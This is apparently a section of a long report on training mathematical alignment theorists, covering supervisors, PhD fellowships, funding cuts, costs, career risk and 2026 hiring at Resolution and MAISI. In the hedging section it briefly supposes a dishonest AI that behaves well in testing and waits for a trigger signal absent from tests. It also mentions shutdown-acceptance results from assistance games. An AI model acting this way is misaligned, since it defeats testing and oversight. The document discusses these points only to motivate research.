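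Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. Its best-known theoretical idea is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it doesn't know and has to learn from the person's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed the idea with Russell and others as a doctoral student, and showed that under suitable assumptions such a machine has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's wish to do so is evidence that the machine is making a mistake. He is now a professor at MIT and supervises his own students. Other CHAI graduates left academia, including Rohin Shah, who joined DeepMind, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded the nonprofit FAR AI. Most of the centre's students have done more machine learning than pure theory, so it suits a theorist who wants colleagues working on alignment better than one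 who mainly needs to learn difficult mathematics.

Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon works on game theory and decision theory for AI systems that interact with each other. Caspar Oesterheld began his doctorate with Conitzer at Duke and moved with him to Carnegie Mellon. One of their joint papers is about two people who delegate a strategic interaction to representatives, such as AI agents, but can't predict how the representatives will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer study when the two people can change the representatives' instructions so that both do at least as well as they would have under the old ones, however the representatives would have played. The two people can then agree to the change without agreeing on which outcome was likely. Conitzer was an established game theorist for years before he turned to AI safety, so his students get a supervisor with conventional standing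 as well as an interest in their subject. Oesterheld has already passed on some of his training through MATS, which has supported theoretical work including his cooperative AI research, according to *Talent needs in technical AI safety*.

At the University of Melbourne, singular learning theory quickly attracted a group of students to alignment. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer and logician, said in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that he and his colleagues had been studying the theory for only three or four years. When Timaeus launched in 2023, with Murfet as research director, it named five Melbourne doctoral students among its collaborators: Edmund Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani. Chen and Lau were first authors of the first two papers on Timaeus's list of outputs, Chen's on sudden changes during the training of a toy neural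 network and Lau's on measuring the learning coefficient.

Some of the group's students wrote master's theses. Liam Carroll wrote his with Murfet in 2021, on phase transitions in neural networks, then worked independently on a grant. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, he now researches AI safety at the institute in a job that Timaeus partly funds. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts also wrote his thesis with the Melbourne group, and co-authored a paper with Russell before becoming a research assistant in Krueger's laboratory. A supervisor can evidently start people off in alignment theory with a master's thesis, which takes about a year, compared with four for a doctorate.

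### Supervisors who leave

Murfet left the university in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. At least some of the students continued their research. Gerraty, who came to the subject from conformal field theory, describes himself on his website as a doctoral student at Melbourne using singular learning theory to study what a network has computed. He had been giving seminars as a doctoral student since November 2023, so he was at least a year into his degree when Murfet left. In August 2025 he spoke about his research at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference.

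The teaching plans may have been more fragile. Timaeus had hoped to pilot a Melbourne course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" in late 2024, modelled on the graduate courses in mathematical methods that physicists take. It is unclear whether the course ran, and Murfet left within a few months. A course like this could have reached mathematics students who had never considered alignment, and it is something a department can offer but a nonprofit mostly can't.

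Murfet still trains people, mentoring fellows with Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. His move may even have helped alignment research, since he can now work on it full time. But students who want a doctorate in singular learning theory have one fewer professor to apply to.

In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal and announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he was leaving the university within weeks. He had co-written a paper the year before on ways AI might kill most or all of humanity, and said that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine-learning laboratory. Very few mathematics departments have a professor who can supervise very hard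 mathematics and who thinks AI safety is the most important question of our time. Toronto lost one when Tsimerman left, though it didn't lose an alignment group, because his research was in pure mathematics.

Other professors may follow him. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* claims that "droves of academics" are considering jobs at leading AI companies, many without having heard the basic arguments that AI could be catastrophic. This is only an impression, but Hutter, Murfet and Tsimerman all moved in the same direction, so anyone applying to work with a professor interested in alignment has reason to ask how long the professor plans to stay.

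### How many theorists universities could train

Nobody has a reliable count of professors who can supervise alignment theory, but the system is likely to be small. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 15 supervisors with three students each, and a degree takes five years. Nine of the 45 students would graduate each year if nobody dropped out. If only one supervisor in eight would allow a completely new approach, as Benson-Tilsen's guess roughly implies, about one graduate a year would have had that freedom.

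There are so few supervisors that even a few departures matter. If two leave each year and one arrives, fifteen supervisors become ten after five years, and with three students each, those ten will eventually produce six graduates a year. Replacing supervisors is slow because a doctorate takes about five years, usually followed by a few more as a postdoctoral researcher before becoming a professor. By then, many of the best graduates will have gone to AI companies, like Hutter's students.

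The 15 supervisors could train more researchers by sharing students with mathematicians. Suppose each supervisor spends 40 hours a year per student. Taking two students instead of three would free 40 hours, enough to give eight hours a year to each of five students whose formal supervisors are in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The 15 would then be guiding 30 students of their own and 75 of other people's, and 21 would graduate each year instead of nine. Eight hours a year is an hour's conversation every six or seven weeks, which is enough to tell a student that a theorem wouldn't matter before they spend a year proving it. The plan needs up to 75 places with mathematicians who are willing to supervise a thesis on a subject they don't know, and money to pay the students.

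## Fellowships that pay for doctoral study

Doctoral students in mathematics and computer science rarely pay for their own degrees. Their funding usually comes from teaching, a supervisor's research grant or a studentship, any of which can make it harder to work on alignment theory.

Most doctoral students in American mathematics departments teach in exchange for tuition and a stipend. They lead classes and mark homework, often for up to 20 hours a week. Teaching doesn't restrict their research topic, but 20 hours a week for 30 weeks is 600 hours, about a third of a working year.

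Doctoral students in computer science rely more on their supervisors' grants. The supervisor has promised a funder results on particular problems and employs the student to help produce them. A student on a grant for making image classifiers more robust can't easily spend two years working out how to define an agent.

British students usually need a studentship, which covers fees and pays a stipend. The stipend is at least £20,780 in 2025–26 for UKRI-funded students. Some studentships are for a project the supervisor has already described, and others belong to a centre for doctoral training with its own theme. Departments may also have a few that are open to applicants in any area. These suit an unusual topic best, but applicants from many areas compete for them.

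An outside fellowship pays for a student regardless of what the supervisor's grants cover. It frees the student from most teaching and lets a professor without funding accept an applicant they like. The supervisor no longer has a financial reason to control the topic but, as Benson-Tilsen worried, still wants students who publish well and get good jobs. The fellowship may also change less than it seems to, because a department that would have supported the student anyway can spend the savings on someone with no interest in alignment.

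### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The best-known AI safety fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who funded it with a donation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, it covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and provides an annual stipend of $40,000 at universities in the US, UK and Canada. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, describes $40,000 as the maximum and says the institute adjusts the stipend to local conditions in other countries.

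Fellows also get $10,000, probably each year, for expenses such as travel and computing. Jones and Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* both list this under annual funding, but the institute's current description mentions only "a $10,000 fund".

The Future of Life Institute's fellowship is open to people of any nationality who are starting a doctorate and plan to work on AI existential safety, and to existing students who could not otherwise get funding for such work. Existential safety means reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. The institute counts theoretical work, such as formalisms for analysing advanced AI systems, as far as it helps to predict or prevent such catastrophes. A student of singular learning theory would therefore have to explain how the geometry helps to do so. Work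 that only makes AI more capable does not automatically count.

Applicants have to win a place at a university as well as the fellowship. The institute reimburses shortlisted applicants' fees for up to five doctoral applications. According to Jones, 25 academics reviewed almost 100 applications in the first round and chose eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher.

Fellows must also agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship. A fellow who first spent a little over two years as a postdoctoral researcher would owe nothing. The charity must be acceptable to both the fellow and the Future of Life Institute, and the pledge sets no end date for the donations. It covers companies that the institute considers to be racing to build AI at or above human level without pushing for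 strong binding regulation, and the institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The institute considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow works for such a company, even on safety.

The institute wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, which is reasonable when companies employ so many of the people who judge whether their systems are safe. But the pledge is a heavy burden for a theorist who can't find an academic job, since these companies have hired many of the field's graduates, including three of Hutter's students. Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in the first class, has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*. The 2022 announcement of his class doesn't mention a pledge.

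The latest round of the Future of Life Institute's fellowship programme closed on 21 November 2025. The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for a decision. Anyone hoping to start a doctorate in 2027 therefore cannot count on its funding.

### How many fellows are theorists

The Future of Life Institute lists 17 doctoral fellows: eight in the class of 2022, two each in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and three in 2026. The yearly figures are slightly uncertain, because an older version of the list puts Yawen Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge and the current one puts him in the class of 2026 at Oxford.

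Caspar Oesterheld, Conitzer's student at Carnegie Mellon, clearly counts as a theorist, even if the term is limited to fellows whose doctoral research seems to produce mainly definitions, theorems or formal arguments. According to the Future of Life Institute's page *Caspar Oesterheld*, most of his work addresses learning-theoretic and game-theoretic questions about AI agents with conflicting objectives.

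Three other fellows are borderline, judging by the Future of Life Institute's pages *Johannes Treutlein*, *Erik Jenner* and *Samyak Jain*. Treutlein planned both empirical and theoretical research. Jenner had worked on the theory of reward functions before his doctorate. Jain studies how neural networks learn and why they generalise, which researchers can investigate with proofs or experiments. So one of the 17 fellows is clearly a theorist, or four if these three are included.

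Most of the others work on subjects such as robustness, reinforcement learning and language models. In the 2026 class, Zhang describes her research as alignment, safety and the evaluation of language-model agents, while Lisa Thiergart works on AI security, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*. The first round did support agent foundations, but through its postdoctoral award to Nisan Stiennon at Berkeley. Without a breakdown of the applications, it is impossible to tell whether few theorists applied or the reviewers preferred experimental work.

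Oesterheld has since finished his doctorate and joined the nonprofit Redwood Research, where he works on how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. Another fellow, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at Toronto and can supervise students. She works on language models, so she adds to the supply of supervisors for AI safety but adds little for theory.

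### Cooperative AI and the Alignment Project

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Its fellowship is for current and incoming doctoral students at accredited universities anywhere in the world. The foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications for the first class. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 for the second, from which the foundation chose 14 fellows.

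Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellows still need somebody else to pay for their doctorates. They get yearly budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, along with invitations to events and access to the foundation's researchers. Only fellows also named Scholars get money for living expenses, up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. The foundation says Scholars are in the top 1 per cent of applicants, which would be two or three people out of 240.

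By the same rule, one of the 14 is clearly a theorist. Kiriaki Fragkia, at Carnegie Mellon, works on machine-learning theory and algorithmic game theory. Five others could qualify if the rule is read generously: Michelle Si, Tianyi Qiu, Alistair Letcher, Akash Agrawal and Annie Ulichney. Si, for example, formalises how groups reach consensus, but combines this with cognitive science and human-computer interaction, and Qiu does both empirical and theoretical work on what AI systems should be aligned to. A student of debate protocols might fit this fellowship, since debate involves two AI systems with opposed goals, but a student of singular learning theory probably wouldn't.

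The Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI with governments, companies and charities as partners, suits theory better. Many of the open problems that UK AISI offers to complexity and learning theorists come from its research agenda. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and announced grants to 60 projects.

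These grants pay for research projects, so a doctoral student would normally be funded through a supervisor who had budgeted for the post. It is unclear how many students the fund supports. At the 2025–26 minimum stipend, with about £5,000 a year for fees, a British student costs roughly £103,000 over four years. The smallest grant would cover less than half of that, and a student on a two-year project would need to find more money partway through the thesis. The student would also have to work on the project's problem, which may be ideal for someone who wants to improve debate but would not suit someone who wants three years to explore.

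### Public money in 2025 and 2026

Private fellowships support a handful of students a year. Most American theorists depend on public money, either directly or through their departments, and that funding became less reliable in 2025.

The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship is the closest thing the US has to an outside fellowship for any topic in science. For three years, it pays the student a stipend of $37,000 a year and the university $16,000 a year. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents are eligible. Winners can work with any supervisor who will take them, and they can combine the fellowship with private support. Ulichney, for example, holds one alongside her Cooperative AI fellowship.

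The foundation offered 1,000 of these fellowships in April 2025, about half as many as in 2024, and added 500 in June. It then made second-year graduate students ineligible for the 2026 competition. This change is bad for alignment theory, because students who discover alignment in their second year now have to find money elsewhere.

Grants to professors became less secure too. In the summer of 2025 the government suspended the foundation's grants to UCLA, including one held by the Fields medallist Terence Tao, until a judge ordered them restored in August. A student paid from such a grant can lose their stipend because of a dispute unrelated to mathematics. The government also proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress refused, and in January 2026 approved about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.

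By then some universities had decided to admit fewer students. The University of Pittsburgh paused doctoral admissions in February 2025. In October, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences planned to cut doctoral places in its science division, which includes mathematics, by more than 75 per cent for two years.

A department with three places instead of ten will probably take fewer chances on applicants with unusual interests. An outside fellowship especially helps these applicants, because the department can admit them without paying their stipends. But the largest private fellowship for AI safety stopped taking applications at about the same time. Even if it had stayed open, it could not have replaced the lost public money, because it has supported 17 students in five classes, while the National Science Foundation made about 500 fewer awards in 2025 than in 2024.

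### What one fellow costs

A Buterin fellow can receive up to $40,000 a year to live on, plus a $10,000 research fund for expenses. Over five years, not counting tuition, that comes to at most $250,000 if the fund is paid annually, or $210,000 if it is paid once.

Iliad runs a three-month mentored fellowship in alignment theory and gives each fellow $18,000 in allowances. With $1 million, a funder could support four doctoral fellows for five years or 55 Iliad fellows for three months. A doctoral fellow costs less per month, at about $4,200 compared with $6,000.

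The doctoral figure excludes tuition, which at $30,000 a year would bring the total to $400,000, equal to the Iliad figure for 22 fellows. It also excludes the supervisor's time, which is scarcer than money. The Iliad figure excludes staff and mentors' time.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, once ran a similar fellowship. According to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, it committed about $7.5 million to the 33 students in its classes of 2019 to 2022, or $226,000 each, including tuition. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five students in the 2022 class, and counting each of those five as half a student raises the average to about $245,000. A whole doctorate would cost more, because some students were already well into their degrees. Adam Gleave, for example, was in his fifth year.

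Open Philanthropy gave its fellows broad freedom to decide which research would be most valuable. Most were experimental machine-learning researchers, but Daniel Kunin at Stanford used ideas from physics to build theoretical models of how neural networks learn. The programme has since ended.

The comparison with Iliad also doesn't account for what fellows already knew. A short fellowship looks cheap when somebody else has paid for the fellow's doctorate in mathematics. A fellow who doesn't know enough mathematics won't learn it in three months, even if the programme can take more people for the same money.

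The comparison also doesn't show how many additional theorists the money produces. If half of the doctoral fellows would have found other support and done the same work, the cost of each additional one doubles to $500,000. The choice of fellows affects the cost per theorist even more. Seventeen Buterin fellows at $250,000 each would cost $4.25 million, and only one of the actual 17 is clearly a theorist. The institute set out to support AI safety in general, but a donor who mainly wants theorists should restrict the fellowship to theory.

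### Supervisors, examiners and jobs

A fellowship doesn't come with a supervisor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* directs applicants to its list of researchers to find a faculty mentor. Benson-Tilsen was harshly critical of the professors the institute lists.

The institute asks more of postdoctoral applicants. They must name a mentor, usually a professor, who commits in writing to support their research on AI existential safety, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. A doctoral fellowship for theorists could copy this rule at no cost to the funder and ask the supervisor to confirm in writing that a thesis made up mainly of definitions would be acceptable.

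The letter would not bind the examiners. If they demand major changes, a funder can pay for an extra year, but it has no say in whether they consider a new theory of agency to be mathematics, philosophy or neither. It also can't make a department hire the graduate. A Buterin fellow who takes a job at a big AI company instead may have to give away half the salary.

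## Career risk for students of a niche theory

Career risk is the chance that a student will finish a doctorate and find that nobody will pay for more of the same research, even if the student had a fellowship, a willing supervisor and a good thesis. Every doctoral student faces this risk, but it is higher than usual for students of a niche theory, which perhaps a few dozen people in the world work on.

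### Too few academic posts

Universities award many more doctorates than they need to replace their professors. In the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, the median programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025. At that rate, a department awards 13 or 14 doctorates for each professor over a 30-year career, and the professor leaves one vacancy. Colleges that award no doctorates hire some of the other graduates, but most will have to work outside universities. Mathematics has a similar problem. *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) draws on surveys in which only a fraction of postdoctoral researchers eventually got faculty posts.

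The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* gives the plans of people who earned doctorates at American universities in 2024. A companion table, *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, covers computer science.

| Field of doctorate | Postdoctoral post (%) | Other definite job (%) | Still looking (%) | Straight to tenure track (%) |
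|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.7 | 27.4 | 29.6 | about 5 |
| Statistics | 23.3 | 53.1 | 22.3 | about 10 |
| Computer science | 21.6 | 54.9 | 21.4 | about 9 |

The last column is the product of three published figures. In mathematics, 27.4 per cent of graduates had a definite job, 61.7 per cent of those jobs were in academia, and 31.4 per cent of the academic jobs were on the tenure track, so about 43 of the 811 graduates had a tenure-track job. More will get such jobs after a few years as postdoctoral researchers.

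The job market for mathematicians was also getting worse. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics found that the share of new mathematics doctorates still looking for a position rose from 23.9 per cent in 2023 to 29.6 per cent in 2024. Among those with a definite job, the share going into industry fell from 40.3 to 27.5 per cent.

Many of those still looking for work at graduation find it within months. The American Mathematical Society's *Report on the 2017–2018 New Doctorate Recipients* put unemployment at 5.9 per cent in late 2018. The rate was 11 per cent for graduates of small private mathematics departments and 2.7 per cent for graduates in statistics and biostatistics. The job market has changed since then, but statisticians probably still have the advantage.

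Computer scientists seem to do better still. The Computing Research Association found that 61.7 per cent of new computing doctoral graduates from American universities in 2025 whose outcomes were known were in industry, 32.2 per cent were in academia and only 0.7 per cent were unemployed. However, departments had lost track of 578 of their 2,093 graduates, and those without a job may be less willing to tell their old department. In the departments that report every year, the share of graduates in academia fell from 40.1 per cent in 2024 to 33.1 per cent in 2025.

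Niche theorists face worse odds than these because mathematics departments advertise posts in algebra or probability, but rarely if ever in agent foundations. They therefore have to compete for general posts against people whose subject the hiring committee already knows.

### Journals and committees that don't recognise the work

Functional decision theory is an example of how this can go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that created much of agent foundations. Under the theory, an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for every copy of itself and for anyone who predicts it accurately by simulating how it decides. In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote on his blog that he had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which had rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant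 point but fell short in its clarity, arguments and treatment of existing work. Two years later the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the best in the subject, published a paper by Soares and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein defending the same theory.

A leading journal was willing to publish the theory when someone trained in the discipline helped present it. Yudkowsky and Soares already had jobs, so they could withstand a rejection. A student in the last year of a doctorate can't easily wait two years for a suitable co-author, and a hiring committee that sees only a rejected paper and some forum posts has little reason to look further.

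### Supervisors, sponsors and donors who move on

When a supervisor leaves, as Murfet left Melbourne, a student in a niche area may find nobody else in the country to supervise them, while a student in a popular area can usually find another professor in the same department.

A nonprofit that sponsors an agenda can also abandon it. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that in the early 2010s MIRI described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and tried to divide it into problems that mathematicians would enjoy. The commenter adds that MIRI later "mostly gave up" on solving its technical agenda in time. MIRI's own announcements are broadly consistent with this account, although the retreat took several years. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that a largely unpublished research programme, begun in 2017, had gone badly enough for its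 leaders to look for alternatives, but its separate work on agent foundations continued. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and by that summer it had parted ways with its agent foundations team.

A student who started a six-year American doctorate in 2018, hoping to join that team, would have graduated just as the team was leaving. Several of its former members have since joined Resolution, but only after about two years, and they had reputations that a new graduate would lack.

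Small groups can also run short of money while still committed to their theory. Kosoy and Alex Appel are the only researchers at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which works on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for money to hire and train a third researcher for about a year, but she raised nothing there.

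CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from five sources, including the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, two funds that support work on risks from AI, and MIRI. Some of this funding was insecure. Two of the sources, including MIRI, had given their money to Kosoy personally instead of to the group. Another was a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a randomly chosen winner decides where the whole sum goes, so CORAL could not rely on it to pay salaries.

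The failed appeal shows how few jobs there can be for a specialist, although it was made on only one website and CORAL may have been able to find the money elsewhere. The new post would have increased CORAL's staff by half, and a student who had spent five years learning Kosoy's methods would have found that the most obvious employer could not afford to hire anyone.

### Effects on mental health

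Uncertain work can also harm students before they start looking for jobs. Doctoral students often report depression and anxiety in surveys, but unwell students may be more likely to respond, and may have been unwell before they enrolled. Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, addressed both problems with official Swedish records of who collected psychiatric medication, which cover everyone and start before the doctorate.

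In their 2024 working paper, Bergvall and colleagues began with the 37,134 people who started a doctorate in Sweden between 2006 and 2017. They kept 20,085 after excluding mainly people who had no Swedish master's degree or who were in fields where students spend much of their time on clinical work. They compared these students with people of the same sex and age who had finished a master's degree in the same field at about the same time and had never started a doctorate. They looked at whether each person collected antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs or sleeping pills in a given year. Students who dropped out stayed in the sample, since they may have left because of poor health.

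Before the doctorate, the two groups took this medication at similar rates. Relative to the comparison group, the students' use then rose, and by the fifth year it was about 40 per cent higher than before they started. Since 7 per cent had been taking medication in the year before they enrolled, that is roughly three extra people in every hundred. Use fell after the fifth year, when most of them graduated. The increase was proportionally larger than the one that follows a parent's unexpected death, and it lasted longer.

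Hospital admissions for mental disorders followed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely that students had just become more willing to see a doctor. But people who choose a doctorate may differ from those who stop at a master's degree, and some might have become ill in any demanding job. The increase appeared in every broad field except the medical and health sciences, perhaps because those students often have a secure profession to return to, though this is a guess.

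Bergvall and colleagues did not study alignment theorists separately. Theorists elsewhere could fare worse than the average Swedish student, who usually has a salary and the legal protections of an employee. Earlier surveys link distress among doctoral students to career insecurity, little control over their work and poor relations with supervisors. A student developing a niche theory on a sceptical professor's grant could easily have all three problems.

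### Who was hiring in 2026

The job market for alignment theorists improved suddenly in 2026, when Resolution (formerly Sequent) received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution is recruiting theorists as research scientists at salaries well above what universities and nonprofits normally pay, though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. It also plans to use a small part of the grant to fund good alignment research elsewhere.

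The grant is very large for this field. The base alone would fund CORAL for 270 years if its spending stayed at $400,000 a year.

Resolution has also revived the agenda that MIRI dropped. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team consists of himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and will continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. Their projects include a theory of concepts, work on trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. They will recruit more experienced researchers first, and interns and junior researchers later. This order is sensible for a new team, but recent graduates can't count on a job there yet.

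Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. This is a serious consideration for students, because if the team's leaders became convinced that time was short, they might switch to something else, as MIRI did.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) will help students less directly. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced models. The institute aims to find precise methods for measuring the risks of AI. Hemmadi describes its scientific director, Tsimerman, as on leave from the University of Toronto, so he may return there. Coefficient Giving provided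 an initial $10 million.

MAISI's places are for professors, but they could reduce students' career risk. A professor who has spent a semester on AI safety is more likely to supervise a thesis on it, examine one competently and support its author on a hiring committee. If ten of the 30 professors each took one student after returning home, ten theorists would have supervisors with permanent posts in recognised departments.

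ARC is another possible employer for people who like its approach, and one commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recommends sending mathematicians there. But it is much smaller than Resolution expects to become, and most of its open problems are specific to its own methods.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder and also provided MAISI's first funding. A graduate could move from one to the other and still depend on the same donor, which has already ended one fellowship programme. Resolution hopes to raise money elsewhere once it has shown results, and expects that the OpenAI Foundation and people enriched by Anthropic's stock-market flotation may give a great deal. More donors would spread the risk, but the wealth of these donors would depend on AI companies doing well.

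Timing is also a problem for students. If Resolution grew to 100 people and each cost $400,000 a year, including computing, it would spend $40 million a year and the base grant would last less than three years. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will graduate in about 2031 or later, so the current grant is little evidence of whether Resolution will be able to hire them.

### Too many applicants for some posts

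Resolution's money has also attracted many applicants. In 2026, a mathematical physicist who was leaving a postdoc for AI safety reported that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because there were too many, and that Resolution's hiring managers were focusing on less developed areas instead. This is one person's account, and the team may reopen applications. But learning theory is a large academic field, so it makes sense that a well-paid learning theory team would quickly get many applications.

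More mathematicians may soon want such jobs, because many fear that AI will take the ones they have. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, written by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues losing confidence that their life's work matters. A year earlier, colleagues did not believe the author's warnings about AI. Now they ask what they should do, and the author has no good answer.

One commenter in the discussion doubts that most mathematicians will lose their jobs, and another points out that the most important results so far have come from strong professionals who use AI. The fear of job losses matters to students even if it turns out to be wrong, because a new graduate may have to compete with a frightened professor who has 20 years of publications.

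A specialist in an obscure formalism has fewer rivals for jobs. If Resolution's agent foundations team advertised a junior post, perhaps 15 applicants would understand its work well, while hundreds could claim to know learning theory. But there might be no such post in the year the specialist graduates.

### A thesis that two fields value

Students often try to reduce career risk by writing a thesis that a recognised field would value even if nobody cared about alignment. Suppose two students are equally able and equally worried about AI. One hedges by writing a thesis in statistical learning theory, which studies how well a system that has learned from some examples will do on new ones. The other, the specialist, uses Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's formalism for describing agents. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the things an agent could do and whose columns are the ways the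 rest of the world could be. Each cell contains the outcome. The specialist can compare and combine these tables to study, for example, when several people count as a single agent.

The specialist may find about 20 people who know the formalism, while the learning theorist can choose from hundreds of possible examiners in computer science, statistics and mathematics. Many of the 20 will have worked with the student's mentor, which may rule them out as independent examiners, and few of the rest will hold university posts. A category theorist could check the proofs, because mathematicians have studied very similar tables, called Chu spaces, but might have no opinion on the definitions.

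Citations follow the same pattern. Researchers who have never heard of the author can cite a useful new bound in learning theory, while a paper on Cartesian frames will get most of its citations from a small group, many of whom post their work on forums that hiring committees don't search.

Learning theorists and specialists in Cartesian frames differ most in who will hire them. Statistics and computer science departments, banks and technology companies all hire learning theorists, as does Resolution when it is taking applications. A specialist who wants a job that uses Cartesian frames can turn only to Resolution's agent foundations team and perhaps a few independent researchers with grants. The specialist could still get a programming job or teach, but the thesis would be of little help.

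Writing a thesis in a recognised field such as ordinary mathematics reduces a student's career risk, though by less than it would have a few years ago. The benefit depends on the field continuing to hire. If AI systems take over much of the routine work of proving theorems, a mathematics thesis may reduce the risk less than the figures for past graduates suggest.

### What the hedge costs

The learning theorist has this security but does work that is less relevant to alignment. Suppose a system chooses among a million possible rules, and researchers measure each rule's errors on 10,000 random cases. A standard theorem implies that, with 99 per cent probability, no rule's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than √((ln 1,000,000 + ln 100)/20,000), or about three percentage points. The theorem assumes that later cases come from the same source as the test cases, so its guarantee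 does not cover a system that behaves differently outside tests.

The student could weaken the assumption and suppose only that no case is more than ten times as likely in real use as in testing. Then the true error rate in use is at most ten times the true rate in testing. This is easy to prove, and a more refined version might make a respectable paper. But a dishonest system might wait for a signal that never occurs in testing, and then no such limit holds. Learning theorists will like the theorem, but it leaves out the case that made the problem worth studying.

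Something similar can happen in agent foundations. One commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* considers many of the field's problems either too hard or too vague, and says that researchers have to make them tractable without losing all their relevance to AI. Another, a working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these questions, agrees. A student who needs three publishable papers in four years has a strong reason to keep simplifying a problem until it is no longer relevant to AI.

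Hedging by publishing in learning theory can also change which problems students consider good. After four years of referees' reports from learning theorists, a student may come to share their taste and keep choosing similar problems after the thesis, when caution is no longer necessary.

The hedge benefits alignment research as a whole only if the learning theorist spends enough time on alignment. As a rough calculation, suppose that the specialist has a 20% chance of a research job after the doctorate and the learning theorist has a 40% chance. If the specialist would spend all of that job on problems that matter for alignment, the learning theorist would have to spend more than half of theirs on such problems to contribute more on average. For the student, the hedge still offers a better chance of a decent career, even if none of the work helps alignment.

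Students who choose problems that another field values may give up some relevance to alignment, and how much depends on the agenda. A student who proves a new theorem about debate protocols gives up almost none, because complexity theorists can value the proof for their own reasons. Singular learning theory is also fairly safe, since it interests statisticians and geometers independently of alignment. Students in agent foundations give up the most, because the most important questions there often don't yet have a form that another field would recognise.

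Students of a niche theory can sometimes present their work in the terms of an established field. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed, is a theory for agents that can't settle on a single set of probabilities. For example, an agent might know only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 70 per cent of the time. It judges a bet by the worst case, so a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 30. Economists and statisticians have long studied similar ideas under the name of imprecise probability. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy present part of their work as an extension of existing learning theory and prove bounds of a kind that learning theorists already use. Recasting work this way takes months that the student could have used for new results, but it lets the student keep working on the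 original question.

A student can also limit the risk by devoting only part of the thesis to alignment. Two chapters could prove results for learning theorists, and a third could apply the same mathematics to a question that only alignment researchers ask. Examiners who are unsure how to judge the third chapter can still pass the thesis on the strength of the other two. The student should agree on this division with the supervisor early, because otherwise the third chapter will be the one they drop when time runs short.

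## Residencies and mentorship programmes: design and results

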